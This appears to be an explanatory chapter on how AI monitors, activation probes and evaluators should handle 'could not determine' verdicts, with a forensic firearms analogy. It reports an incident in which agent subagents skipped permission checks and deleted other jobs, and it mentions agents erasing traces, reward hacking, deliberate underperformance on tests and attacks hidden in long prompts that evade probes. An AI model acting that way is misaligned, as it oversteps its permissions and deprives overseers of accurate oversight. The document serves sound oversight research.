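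Sometimes no later review can settle a case because the necessary records don't exist. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not covered by logging or monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. People noticed the incident only because of the deletions.

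Sampling leaves most traffic unchecked by design. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors covered 25% of potentially consequential tool calls from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools. The security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment all occurred in the second category. A report that counted the unreviewed 99.8% of transcripts there as passes would greatly overstate how much was checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

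### The reviewers' load

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and its monitor returns "could not determine" for 2% of them. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each of these 20,000 cases, each day's cases would take 1,000 hours to review, which is full-time work for 125 people on eight-hour days.

A company with ten reviewers could handle 1,600 of these cases, or 8%. It would apply its default to the other 92%, so choosing the default well would matter more than improving the reviewers' accuracy.

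The work is also monotonous. If 1% of the uncertain cases are violations, each reviewer will see one about every five hours. Testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and reviewers with a long queue of mostly harmless cases may do the same.

Recording the cause of each undetermined verdict can help reduce this load. If half of the 20,000 cases are timeouts and unreadable replies, automatic retries could remove most of them and bring the load down towards 500 hours. Stronger monitors could then grade the remaining 10,000. One of the three-model combinations that Apollo Research recommends costs $0.89 per session, or $8,900 a day for 10,000 sessions. Even the fastest of the strong judges typically took about 20 seconds, so the combination would be too slow for most live commands, but it could still grade cases that are already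 in a queue.

An automatic second stage can discard real problems too. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second stage of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it lost most of the true alarms. That would reduce 20,000 harmless cases to 108, which one person could read in under six hours. Whether this is worth the lost violations depends on which ones the filter drops. If it always drops the same kind, reviewers won't discover that problem, but they can still discover a recurring problem if the losses are random.

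thezvi also argues that Anthropic's monitors should flag anything they do not understand, in addition to their list of suspected violations. This amounts to asking for an undetermined verdict. It could reveal problems that nobody had thought to list, but Anthropic's reviewers read only about 50 sessions a week, so they could examine no more than a small sample of the additional flags.

### Whether a fast monitor needs a third verdict

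At this speed, there are good reasons to have the monitor answer only yes or no. The next command either runs or doesn't, and hardly any uncertain cases will reach a person in time. An agent can often find another route after a block, so treating uncertain cases as fails may do little harm. A monitor that can abstain may also do so too often, and in the example above, each additional percentage point of abstentions adds 500 hours of review.

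Even when a monitor must either allow or block a command, its log can still record a "could not determine" verdict. The software can block a command and record whether it did so because of a violation, an unknown target or a timeout. This needs only one more field in the log and doesn't slow the agent down.

The agent can use this information too. Older versions of Claude Code gave the agent the same rejection message whether the monitor had judged an action unsafe or the safety filter had refused the check. An agent could therefore have abandoned a harmless approach because the check had failed. These refusals also counted towards the number of blocks after which auto mode pauses, so a user could lose auto mode through no fault of the agent. Claude Code still denies the action when the filter refuses the check, but Anthropic has changed the message to tell the agent that the monitor did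 not judge the action unsafe, and the refusal no longer counts as a block.

The value of a recorded doubt depends on its source. Software can record a timeout with certainty, but signs that an agent may have gone wrong are less reliable. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor based on such signs, which abstains after an agent's second tool error or when the agent's answer contains a number absent from the data it retrieved. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of all tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of that improvement came from giving fewer answers, since abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have reduced the share to about 37%.

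With three open-weight models, the monitor's abstentions were no more accurate than random ones. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, 29.9% of the answers the monitor let through were correct, compared with 44.7% without the monitor. A company should therefore compare a monitor's abstentions with random ones before it pays people to review them. It can log timeouts, unreadable replies and missing checks without this test.

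## Probes that answer true, false or neither

Monitors and safety classifiers judge text. A probe uses the activations of the model that processes the text, so it might detect something the text doesn't show, such as whether the model has any information about a claim it has just written.

### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Real probes use thousands of activations, but suppose one uses only two, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. If a statement produces activations of 0.9 and 0.3, its score is 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1. In a probe for truth, a positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". Developers often convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with a function called a sigmoid, which turns 1 into 0.73.

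The weights come from labelled examples. A mean-difference probe, one of the simplest kinds, subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it a statement's activations lie.

A two-class probe draws one boundary across a direction in the model's activation space, so it classifies every input as true or false, including questions, nonsense and claims about places the model has never encountered. Nothing in the probe's training puts such inputs near the boundary, so they can get extreme scores.

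### The Trilemma study

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, train a probe with a third class. They define the classes by how much support a model's internal knowledge gives to a statement and to its negation:

- true, if support for the statement reaches a threshold;
- false, if support for the negation reaches a threshold, which may be a different one;
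- neither, if both fall short.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad don't require a model's support for a claim and for its negation to add up to 1, as ordinary probabilities do. A model can therefore have support of 0.1 for a claim about an unknown city and 0.1 for its negation, which counts as "neither" if both thresholds are 0.8. If the two levels of support had to add up to 1, "neither" would cover only middling cases such as 0.5 and 0.5.

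Probes that answer true, false or neither are designed without three assumptions behind earlier probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. The second is that a dataset's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no information either way. The third is that the signal is at the final token of a statement. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only becomes true or false at "Latvia", and the signal may change by the full stop.

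The sAwMIL method trains three probes, one each for true, false and "neither" statements. Each probe learns to separate its class from the other two, using all the tokens of a statement. A first round of training finds the tokens that best distinguish the class. The method then labels these high-scoring tokens as examples of the class if they are in the part of the sentence that completes the claim. It labels all other tokens as counterexamples and trains the final probe on both.

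sAwMIL combines its three probes by rescaling their scores, raising e to the power of each, and dividing each result by the total. Rescaled scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither become probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. Conformal prediction then removes the labels it can rule out. If exactly one label remains, sAwMIL gives that label, which may be "neither". Otherwise, it abstains.

The researchers wrote roughly 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, about half of them negated. For the "neither" class they needed claims that no model could have learned, so they invented names with a program that imitates the letter patterns of real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They checked the names against databases and dictionaries, and also searched the web for the invented places, drugs and diseases. Of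 500 invented city names, 219 passed these checks.

The tests covered 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. All date from 2024, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

### Classification, transfer and steering

The study measures accuracy with a correlation between predicted and actual classes, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. When sAwMIL had to classify every test statement, it averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words.

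A simpler three-class probe did about as well. It was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, that used only the last token and averaged about 0.97, 0.82 and 0.89. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that sAwMIL beat the SVM in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, but sAwMIL's scores in that comparison leave out the statements on which it abstained. sAwMIL's clearer advantage is that it works without first locating the end of a claim. When the SVM had to pick its answer from all the tokens of a statement, its averages fell to between about 0.4 and 0.55.

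Transfer is a harder test because it uses subjects absent from the probe's training data. The table gives average scores on the two held-out subjects.

| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference, abstentions counted as "neither" | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three-class SVM, last token | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
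| sAwMIL, only statements it decided | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement over the mean-difference probe comes with the third class, which the SVM also has. sAwMIL adds a few hundredths to the score, and the rest of its apparent lead comes from abstaining on difficult statements. All these figures use the layer that worked best in each test. A developer with unlabelled statements on a new subject could not tell which layer works best and would probably get lower scores.

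The researchers also tested whether the models use the directions the probes found. They stopped a statement just before the word that completes it, shifted the activations along the "true" direction, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. For sAwMIL, the difference was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations and averaged 0.44 standard deviations. TTPD, an earlier two-class probe, reached 0.41, which is statistically indistinguishable from sAwMIL's result, and the mean-difference probe reached 0.16. With sAwMIL, they steered only along the "true" direction, so this test provides no evidence that models use a "neither" signal.

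The "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. The training method could produce some of this asymmetry by itself, because each probe separates its own class from the other two combined. Even if true and false statements were mirror images, a third group off to one side would tilt both directions away from it.

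### Two readings of a score of 0.5

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe score of 0.5 can mean either that the model is uncertain about the statement or that the probe is too weak to detect what the model has learned about it. They argue that nobody can tell which without calibration.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a probe that always returns 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated. A developer also needs to test the probe on statements that the model reliably gets right when asked. If the probe returns 0.5 for those too, the problem is in the probe, and a different layer or more training data may help. If it returns values near 0 or 1 for those and 0.5 only for obscure claims, it is more likely that the model is uncertain about the obscure claims.

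sAwMIL's "neither" and its abstentions correspond roughly to these two readings. "Neither" is a finding that the model has too little information about the claim. An abstention is an undetermined verdict, because the probe's result does not establish which of the three classes applies. A developer who merged them into one "unknown" would lose the distinction that the third class was supposed to provide.

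### Missing knowledge or invented words

Every "neither" statement in the study contains invented names, and every true or false statement contains real ones. A probe that only detected unfamiliar strings of letters could therefore do well on the "neither" statements without measuring knowledge of any claim.

The study's controls rule out some simpler explanations. The invented names imitate real spelling, so the probes are unlikely to recognise them by odd letter combinations. All three classes include negated statements, so the word "not" does not reveal the class. Successful transfer shows that the probes did not just memorise particular names. But invented words appear in all three datasets, so a detector of unfamiliar words would transfer as well.

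When asked directly about the invented cities in a multiple-choice question, Qwen-2.5-14B's chat version chose "neither" 71% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's chat version chose it 27% of the time and usually answered "false". For invented medicines, the Llama model answered "false" even more often and chose "neither" only 1% of the time. It may contain a signal of missing knowledge that does not affect its answers, or the probe may be detecting something else.

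A better test would use real names. A model may have learned about a small town and a country but not whether the town is in that country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing facts that postdate a model's training, which would pair familiar words with answers the model has not learned. Until someone runs such a test, the results support only a detectable difference between statements about real and invented things. A "neither" signal for missing knowledge is one possible explanation for that difference.

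The true and false labels have a related problem. One medical statement concerns PR-104, an experimental cancer drug that some of the models may barely have encountered. It is labeled "true" because the claim is true, although the study rejects labeling on that basis. If a model has no information about the drug, "neither" would correctly reflect that but count as an error. This may partly explain why scores were lowest on medicines.

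### A learned class compared with a threshold

Instead of learning a third class, a probe can keep two classes and abstain when the score is inconclusive. This requires no examples of undetermined cases, and it works when those cases fall near the boundary between true and false.

The Trilemma study used conformal prediction to mark the ranges of scores typical of true and false statements about cities, and treated any statement that did not fit exactly one label as "neither". With Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe separated true statements from false ones well, but it also confidently labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false, because their scores fell within the typical ranges.

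The mean-difference probe averaged about 0.40 on words with this rule, compared with 0.89 for the three-class SVM on the same last token. The comparison favours the SVM because it was trained on invented words made by the same method as those in the test. A classifier that learns "neither" from examples recognises similar cases, but may fail on other kinds of missing knowledge.

A developer who wanted a third class in a sabotage probe would face the same difficulty. For the deleted database, they could create undetermined examples by cutting the decisive line out of complete logs. But the probe might learn to detect the cut instead of the missing evidence, and would then answer "neither" for logs where the cut removed nothing important. The training set should therefore also include harmless cuts, labelled with the correct pass or fail. It also makes sense to keep a threshold for abstention,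 as sAwMIL does, because nobody can list every kind of undetermined case.

### Cascades that begin with a probe

When a probe's result is uncertain, the monitoring system can also pass the case to a language model. The probe itself adds little computation because it reads activations that the monitored model computes anyway.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. On six outside datasets, the best probes gave a random high-stakes conversation a higher score than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average. They did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the compute. With false alarms limited to 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes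 cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

The cascade has the language model grade the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages its scores with the probe's. With one 8-billion-parameter model grading only 40% of the cases, the cascade did as well as that model did when grading all of them. Combining a probe with a language model usually beat using either alone, but no cascade beat the strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B.

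The median works as the centre of the uncertain band there because half of the test cases were high-stakes. If only 1 case in 1,000 were a violation, the median case would almost certainly be harmless, and the difficult cases would lie near the top of the ranking. A company that copied the rule would send the wrong cases to the language model. The researchers also removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or could not rate confidently. The results therefore show how a cascade handles a probe's uncertainty about clear cases, but provide little evidence of how it handles cases that are unclear in themselves.

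A cascade with two fixed thresholds avoids the problem with the median. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe clears a request if its score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and leaves anything in between to a language model. The researchers chose the thresholds using an error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

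The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. When 8% of requests were sent on to a language model such as Flash, the error was lower than with either one alone. This kind of cascade could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These differences are uncertain because the error bars overlap widely. Past a certain point, sending more requests to the language model increased the error, so the probe must have been right in some cases where the language model was wrong.

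The weighted average also hides large differences between kinds of request:

| Share of attacks missed | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the score. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. This solved the problem without training on long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much. Using the simple probe in a cascade would not have reliably solved it, because a diluted attack can score low enough that the cascade accepts it without running the language model.

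Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini. But the second model's answer is final even if the request is ambiguous, as in the system that Li and colleagues tested.

In the same project, the researchers used an automated search to find better attacks. At first the search counted a missing response as a success, which led it to produce prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure.

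### Deception probes on new material

Probes for deception are harder to test than probes for cyberattack requests, because researchers usually have to instruct a model to lie, and the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's honest answers and lies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The prompts for lies all began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to distinguish these formats. Success on new subjects doesn't rule this out, because the formats stayed the same.

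*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters whose claims contradict the facts. The probes differ mainly in their training data. Developers presented some of them as deception detectors but effectively trained them to detect lies, which is narrower because a model can also deceive with true statements.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the ranking score by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 for choosing the best probe for each kind, though the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, probes matched to the kind of deception often did better even when the researchers chose them in advance.

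A company rarely knows in advance how a model might deceive it. It could run several probes, but each one adds false alarms. A low score from one probe is evidence against the kinds of deception the company has tested that probe on. For other kinds, the company should record the verdict as undetermined.

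## Counting undetermined cases in test results

An evaluator has to turn a test's individual verdicts, including the undetermined ones, into a score. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks, and a judge decides whether the agent stayed within its permissions on each. The judge returns "pass" for 70 tasks, "fail" for 10, and "could not determine" for 20. The pass rate depends on how the evaluator counts those 20.

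| Treatment of the 20 undetermined tasks | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |
| Counted as fails | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Counted as passes | 90 of 100 | 90% |

Without further assumptions, the results show only that the pass rate would be between 70% and 90% if all 20 tasks were decided. The 87.5% figure assumes that the undetermined tasks would pass at the same rate as the decided ones.

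A larger test does not narrow this range, because the range's width is the share of undetermined tasks. With 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, the range would still be 70% to 90%. The usual 95% confidence interval around 87.5% would be narrow, from about 86.8% to 88.2%, but it accounts only for random variation in which tasks the evaluator drew.

Sometimes the range is enough to decide whether the agent meets the company's requirement. If the required pass rate is 65%, the agent meets it however the 20 tasks would have turned out, and if it is 95%, the agent falls short either way. If it is 85%, the result of the whole test is undetermined, but a reader given only the 87.5% could conclude that the agent had met the requirement.

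The counting rule can also decide which of two agents scores higher, so an evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could choose the winner. Suppose a second agent passes 80 tasks and fails 15, with 5 undetermined. The first agent leads 87.5% to 84.2% if the evaluator drops the undetermined tasks, but the second leads 80% to 70% if the evaluator counts them as fails.

Counting undetermined cases as fails is cautious in some tests but not in others. In a test of whether an agent respects its permissions, this rule makes the agent look less safe. In a test of whether a model can break into a network, a fail means the model couldn't do it, so the same rule makes the model look safer.

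The evaluator can narrow the range by settling some of the undetermined cases. If a reviewer with server access examines a random 10 of the 20 and finds 4 passes and 6 fails, the range shrinks to between 74% and 84%. The best estimate is then 78%, well below the 87.5% that results from dropping all 20.

### When dropping cases is harmless

Dropping undetermined cases is harmless if the judge's abstentions are unrelated to the outcome. Brief network faults come close to this because they interrupt good and bad runs about equally often, leaving a smaller but representative sample.

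Most other causes are more common in cases where the agent broke a rule. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to break a rule, and its log is also more likely to exceed the length limit. An agent that deletes its traces makes its violations impossible to determine.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, also describe a weaker condition, under which abstention depends only on features that the evaluator can observe. For example, half of the 100 tasks might be short and half long, with all 20 undetermined tasks among the long ones:

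| Tasks | Pass | Fail | Undetermined | Pass rate among decided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 48 | 2 | 0 | 96% |
| 50 long | 22 | 8 | 20 | 73% |

Dropping the 20 tasks gives too little weight to long tasks. Weighting the two groups equally corrects this and gives 84.7%. But the correction works only if abstention is unrelated to the outcome among the long tasks, and the evaluator can't check that without determining the outcomes of some of the undetermined ones.

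### Three scores for one judge

The same problem arises when researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 recent papers on AI judges, most of which graded writing or chatbot answers. The researchers sometimes excluded ties, refusals, invalid outputs and "insufficient information" responses and sometimes merged them into another label, but their papers almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. One partial exception, the paper that introduced MT-Bench, reported agreement both with and without ties.

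Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the effect of the choice with an invented set of 100 judgements about whether an answer meets a criterion, where both the human and the judge may reply "cannot assess".

| Human verdict | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to calculate the judge's accuracy:

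- **Exclude** every case in which either side abstained. That leaves 70 cases, and the two agree on 50 of them, so accuracy is 0.714.
- **Recode** "cannot assess" as "not met". The two then agree on 70 of 100 cases, so accuracy is 0.700.
- **Keep** all three verdicts. The two agree on 60 of 100 cases, so accuracy is 0.600.

The agreement figure of 0.714 covers only cases that both sides decided, so it should be reported with the coverage. Recoding undetermined cases as "not met" is the hardest option to defend, because a judge that abstains on a doubtful case gets the same score as one that guesses "not met". The direction of the bias also depends on the wording of the criterion. "Not met" counts against an answer if the criterion is "gives the correct dose", but in its favour if the criterion is "contains dangerous advice".

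Keeping all three verdicts preserves the most information, but it requires deciding how much each kind of disagreement counts. The score of 0.600 counts an abstention by one side as a complete disagreement. Giving those 20 cases half credit raises it to 0.700. Standard statistics for agreement among several judges also involve such choices. Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements alike, while one common version of Krippendorff's alpha places "cannot assess" halfway between "met" and "not met", so the two can rank judges differently. The halfway placement is a poor fit for a log that lacks its decisive line, since the missing line may show a catastrophe or nothing harmful.

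Even in the 10 cases where both the judge and the person abstained, they may not have really agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch observe that judges typically abstain because the answer lacks necessary information, while people typically do so because the criterion is ambiguous. Recording the reason for each abstention would show whether they had noticed the same problem.

Undetermined verdicts also affect more items when each item has several criteria. If a judge abstains on 2% of criteria at random and each item has ten, about 18% of items will contain at least one abstention. An evaluator who drops all of these items may discard some that could be decided, because an item that must meet every criterion fails if it clearly misses one.

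### Criteria that allow several ratings

People who label test items usually have to choose one rating, even if two are reasonable. The answer key then presents an undetermined case as if it had one correct rating.

In a hypothetical set of 100 chatbot replies, 20 are toxic on one reasonable reading of the rule but not on another. Human raters have to choose one label for each reply, and they mark all 20 as toxic. Judge A does the same but gets 10 of the clear replies wrong, so it agrees with the raters on 90. Judge B gets every clear reply right but marks the 20 ambiguous ones as not toxic, so it agrees on 80. A company that picks the judge that agrees more often with the raters will pick A, although only A made outright mistakes.

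Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices with "response sets", in which a rater selects every reasonable rating, across 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. A response set for "Is this reply toxic?" can be yes, no or both. The researchers chose the best judge by various measures of agreement, then checked how well each chosen judge could decide which outputs to suppress and estimate how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

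The judges differed greatly in how they resolved ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated how often a judge that gave a negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one agreement measure for this task, but choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

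The human data consisted only of forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how people would have filled in response sets. They tried a range of assumptions based on the judges' behaviour. When they assumed that people who chose the negative rating would rarely have accepted the positive one too, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The problem can therefore reach 31%, but a company should not expect it to be that large on a typical task.

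As a remedy, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues prefer to define the task fully in advance, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In a safety test, the form should also have a separate option for missing evidence.

### Invalid test items

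Some items should count as neither a pass nor a fail because the test was faulty. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists wrong reference answers, ambiguous instructions, missing files, unreliable services and scoring rules that require unstated details. OpenAI considers such faults common enough that every evaluator should check for them.

If a model solves 54 of 100 hacking tasks and 10 of the others were impossible because a file was missing, its score on the valid tasks is 60%. Dropping the 10 is correct here, since an impossible task provides no evidence about the model's ability. Counting them as failures would make the model look less capable and therefore safer.

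The evaluator should remove the same tasks for every model and check the solved tasks for faults too, because inspecting only the failures will remove only tasks whose faults lowered the score. A hidden answer file, or a code repository whose history contains the solution, can make a task far too easy.

Cheating by the model, usually called reward hacking, can change a result even more. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only the legitimate ones.

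When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. The same run can be undetermined in a test of capability and a fail in a test for cheating, so an evaluator who deleted it would lose clear evidence that the model cheats.

A model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could write one. Counting the refusal as a failure is reasonable when testing the model with its safeguards, but not when testing what it could do without them. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals. A model may also fail deliberately because it recognises that it is being tested.

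If a model reaches its token limit without solving a task, it has failed to solve the task within that limit, but whether it could solve the task at all is undetermined. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound.

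### The dispute over firearms evidence

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count undetermined verdicts in tests where the organisers know every correct answer. Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on two spent cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or "inconclusive". US judges consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence, so the rule for counting inconclusive verdicts can affect what a jury hears.

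Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons. For 911 pairs from the same gun, the examiners made 851 identifications and 1 false elimination, with 59 inconclusive decisions. For 900 pairs from different guns, they made 572 eliminations and 5 false identifications, with 323 inconclusive decisions. These counts give the following error rates:

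| Treatment of inconclusive decisions | Same gun | Different guns | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.12% | 0.87% | 0.42% |
| Counted as correct | 0.11% | 0.56% | 0.33% |
| Counted as errors | 6.6% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| Counted as eliminations | 6.6% | 0.56% | 3.6% |

The highest overall error rate is about 65 times the lowest, although the examiners' decisions are the same in every row.

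Those who don't count inconclusive decisions as errors point out that the examiner has asserted nothing false. MFRC (2014), a US forensic research centre, presented an influential earlier study of 218 examiners that followed this rule. It found 22 false identifications in 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, or 1.0%. Guyll and colleagues note that the examiners correctly eliminated only 65% of those pairs. Another 34% were inconclusive, so the 1.0% error rate does not mean that examiners reached the correct answer 99% of the time.

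Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive decision can be right or wrong. An examiner makes an error by calling marks inconclusive when they are clear enough to settle the question, or by making an identification from marks too poor to support one. If inconclusive decisions always counted as correct, examiners who called nearly every pair of marks inconclusive would have an error rate close to zero, even if all their other decisions were wrong.

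It is hard to establish which marks are clear enough. Guyll and colleagues discuss a proposal to let a panel of experts decide, but a panel could score an examiner's true identification as an error, change its mind later, or be confidently mistaken. AI evaluators can partly avoid this problem by cutting the decisive line from logs, which makes abstention the correct answer provided that no other evidence settles the case.

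Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, re-examined several firearms studies and separated two kinds of error rate. According to a 2020 summary of the same title by CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work, counting inconclusive decisions as correct is useful for measuring the individual examiner's errors, while counting them as incorrect measures how often the whole process fails to reach the right answer. The researchers thought it inappropriate to exclude inconclusive decisions. They also proposed counting them as eliminations, since neither decision links the suspect's gun to the crime.

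This separation applies well to AI oversight. A monitor that abstains on a cut-off log has made no error, but the company still doesn't know whether its agent deleted customer records. If the monitor's error rate is low and the whole process's failure rate is high, the company would know to repair the logs rather than the monitor. *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, by Swofford, Lund and colleagues, makes a related distinction between whether an examiner followed the method and how well the method performs.

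Guyll and colleagues include inconclusive decisions in the total but count them as neither correct nor incorrect. By that measure, examiners were right on 93% of same-gun pairs but only 64% of different-gun pairs. The data are also direct evidence against dropping undetermined cases, because an inconclusive decision was about 5.5 times as likely when the cartridge cases came from different guns. If the probability of a single gun was 50% beforehand, an inconclusive decision lowers it to about 15%. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

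How informative an inconclusive decision is also depends on the pistol model and the examiner. With one model, inconclusive decisions were about 3 times as likely for different-gun pairs as for same-gun pairs. With the other they were about 49 times as likely, though that figure rests on only three inconclusive same-gun pairs. Some examiners often called different-gun pairs inconclusive, while others rarely or never did. Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’*, therefore treats an examiner's share of inconclusive decisions as a description of how assertive that examiner is. An AI evaluator who knows the answers to the test cases can likewise compare how often a monitor abstains on each kind of case. If it abstains on 30% of staged violations and 5% of harmless runs, an abstention is itself a reason for suspicion.

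*How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) argues against letting examiners answer "inconclusive", on the grounds that they use it for all the hard comparisons, which spoils the data on their accuracy. *Blind testing in firearms* defends the option by comparing it to a toxicology test's detection limit, below which the instrument can't give a reliable reading. Both points are sound, and an evaluator can satisfy both when the judge is software. The judge can return "could not determine" together with the probability it would otherwise have acted on. The evaluator can then measure the judge's accuracy on hard cases without forcing it to present a guess as a verdict.

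*The Neglected Error* (2024) found no consensus on whether an inconclusive decision is an error. It warned that an examiner who reports an inconclusive decision instead of an elimination can make the rate of false eliminations look lower than it is.

### What a report of results must state

A report should give the number of passes, fails and undetermined cases so that readers can calculate the pass rate under any counting rule. If it also gives a single rate, it should state the rule used and the range of possible rates, from counting every undetermined case as a fail to counting every one as a pass. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results.

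Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting abstentions, ties and invalid outputs as separate rates. They also ask for the full table of human and judge verdicts, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If abstentions are concentrated in one kind of task, the report should show this so that readers can decide whether the remaining tasks are representative.

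For tests of whole models, OpenAI's list adds the claim the test is meant to support, the exact system tested, the budget, and the checks for reward hacking, refusals and other faults. The report should also explain how each confirmed fault changed the score. For example, an evaluator who removed 10 broken tasks should say so and give the result with and without them.

A short entry for the agent with 100 tasks could list 70 passes, 10 fails and 20 undetermined cases, of which 12 had cut-off logs, 5 had timeouts and 3 fell under an ambiguous permission rule. It would give the pass rate as between 70% and 90% for all tasks, and 87.5% for the 80 decided tasks. Readers can see from the causes that rerunning the judge on the 5 timeouts could narrow the range by five points, while the 3 ambiguous cases need a ruling from the company.

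## When tests cannot show whether a model is safe

Test scores measure how a model performed on the tasks an evaluator ran. Before releasing the model, a company also needs to know what the model could do in situations nobody tested, and for that purpose its successes on tests are much stronger evidence than its failures.

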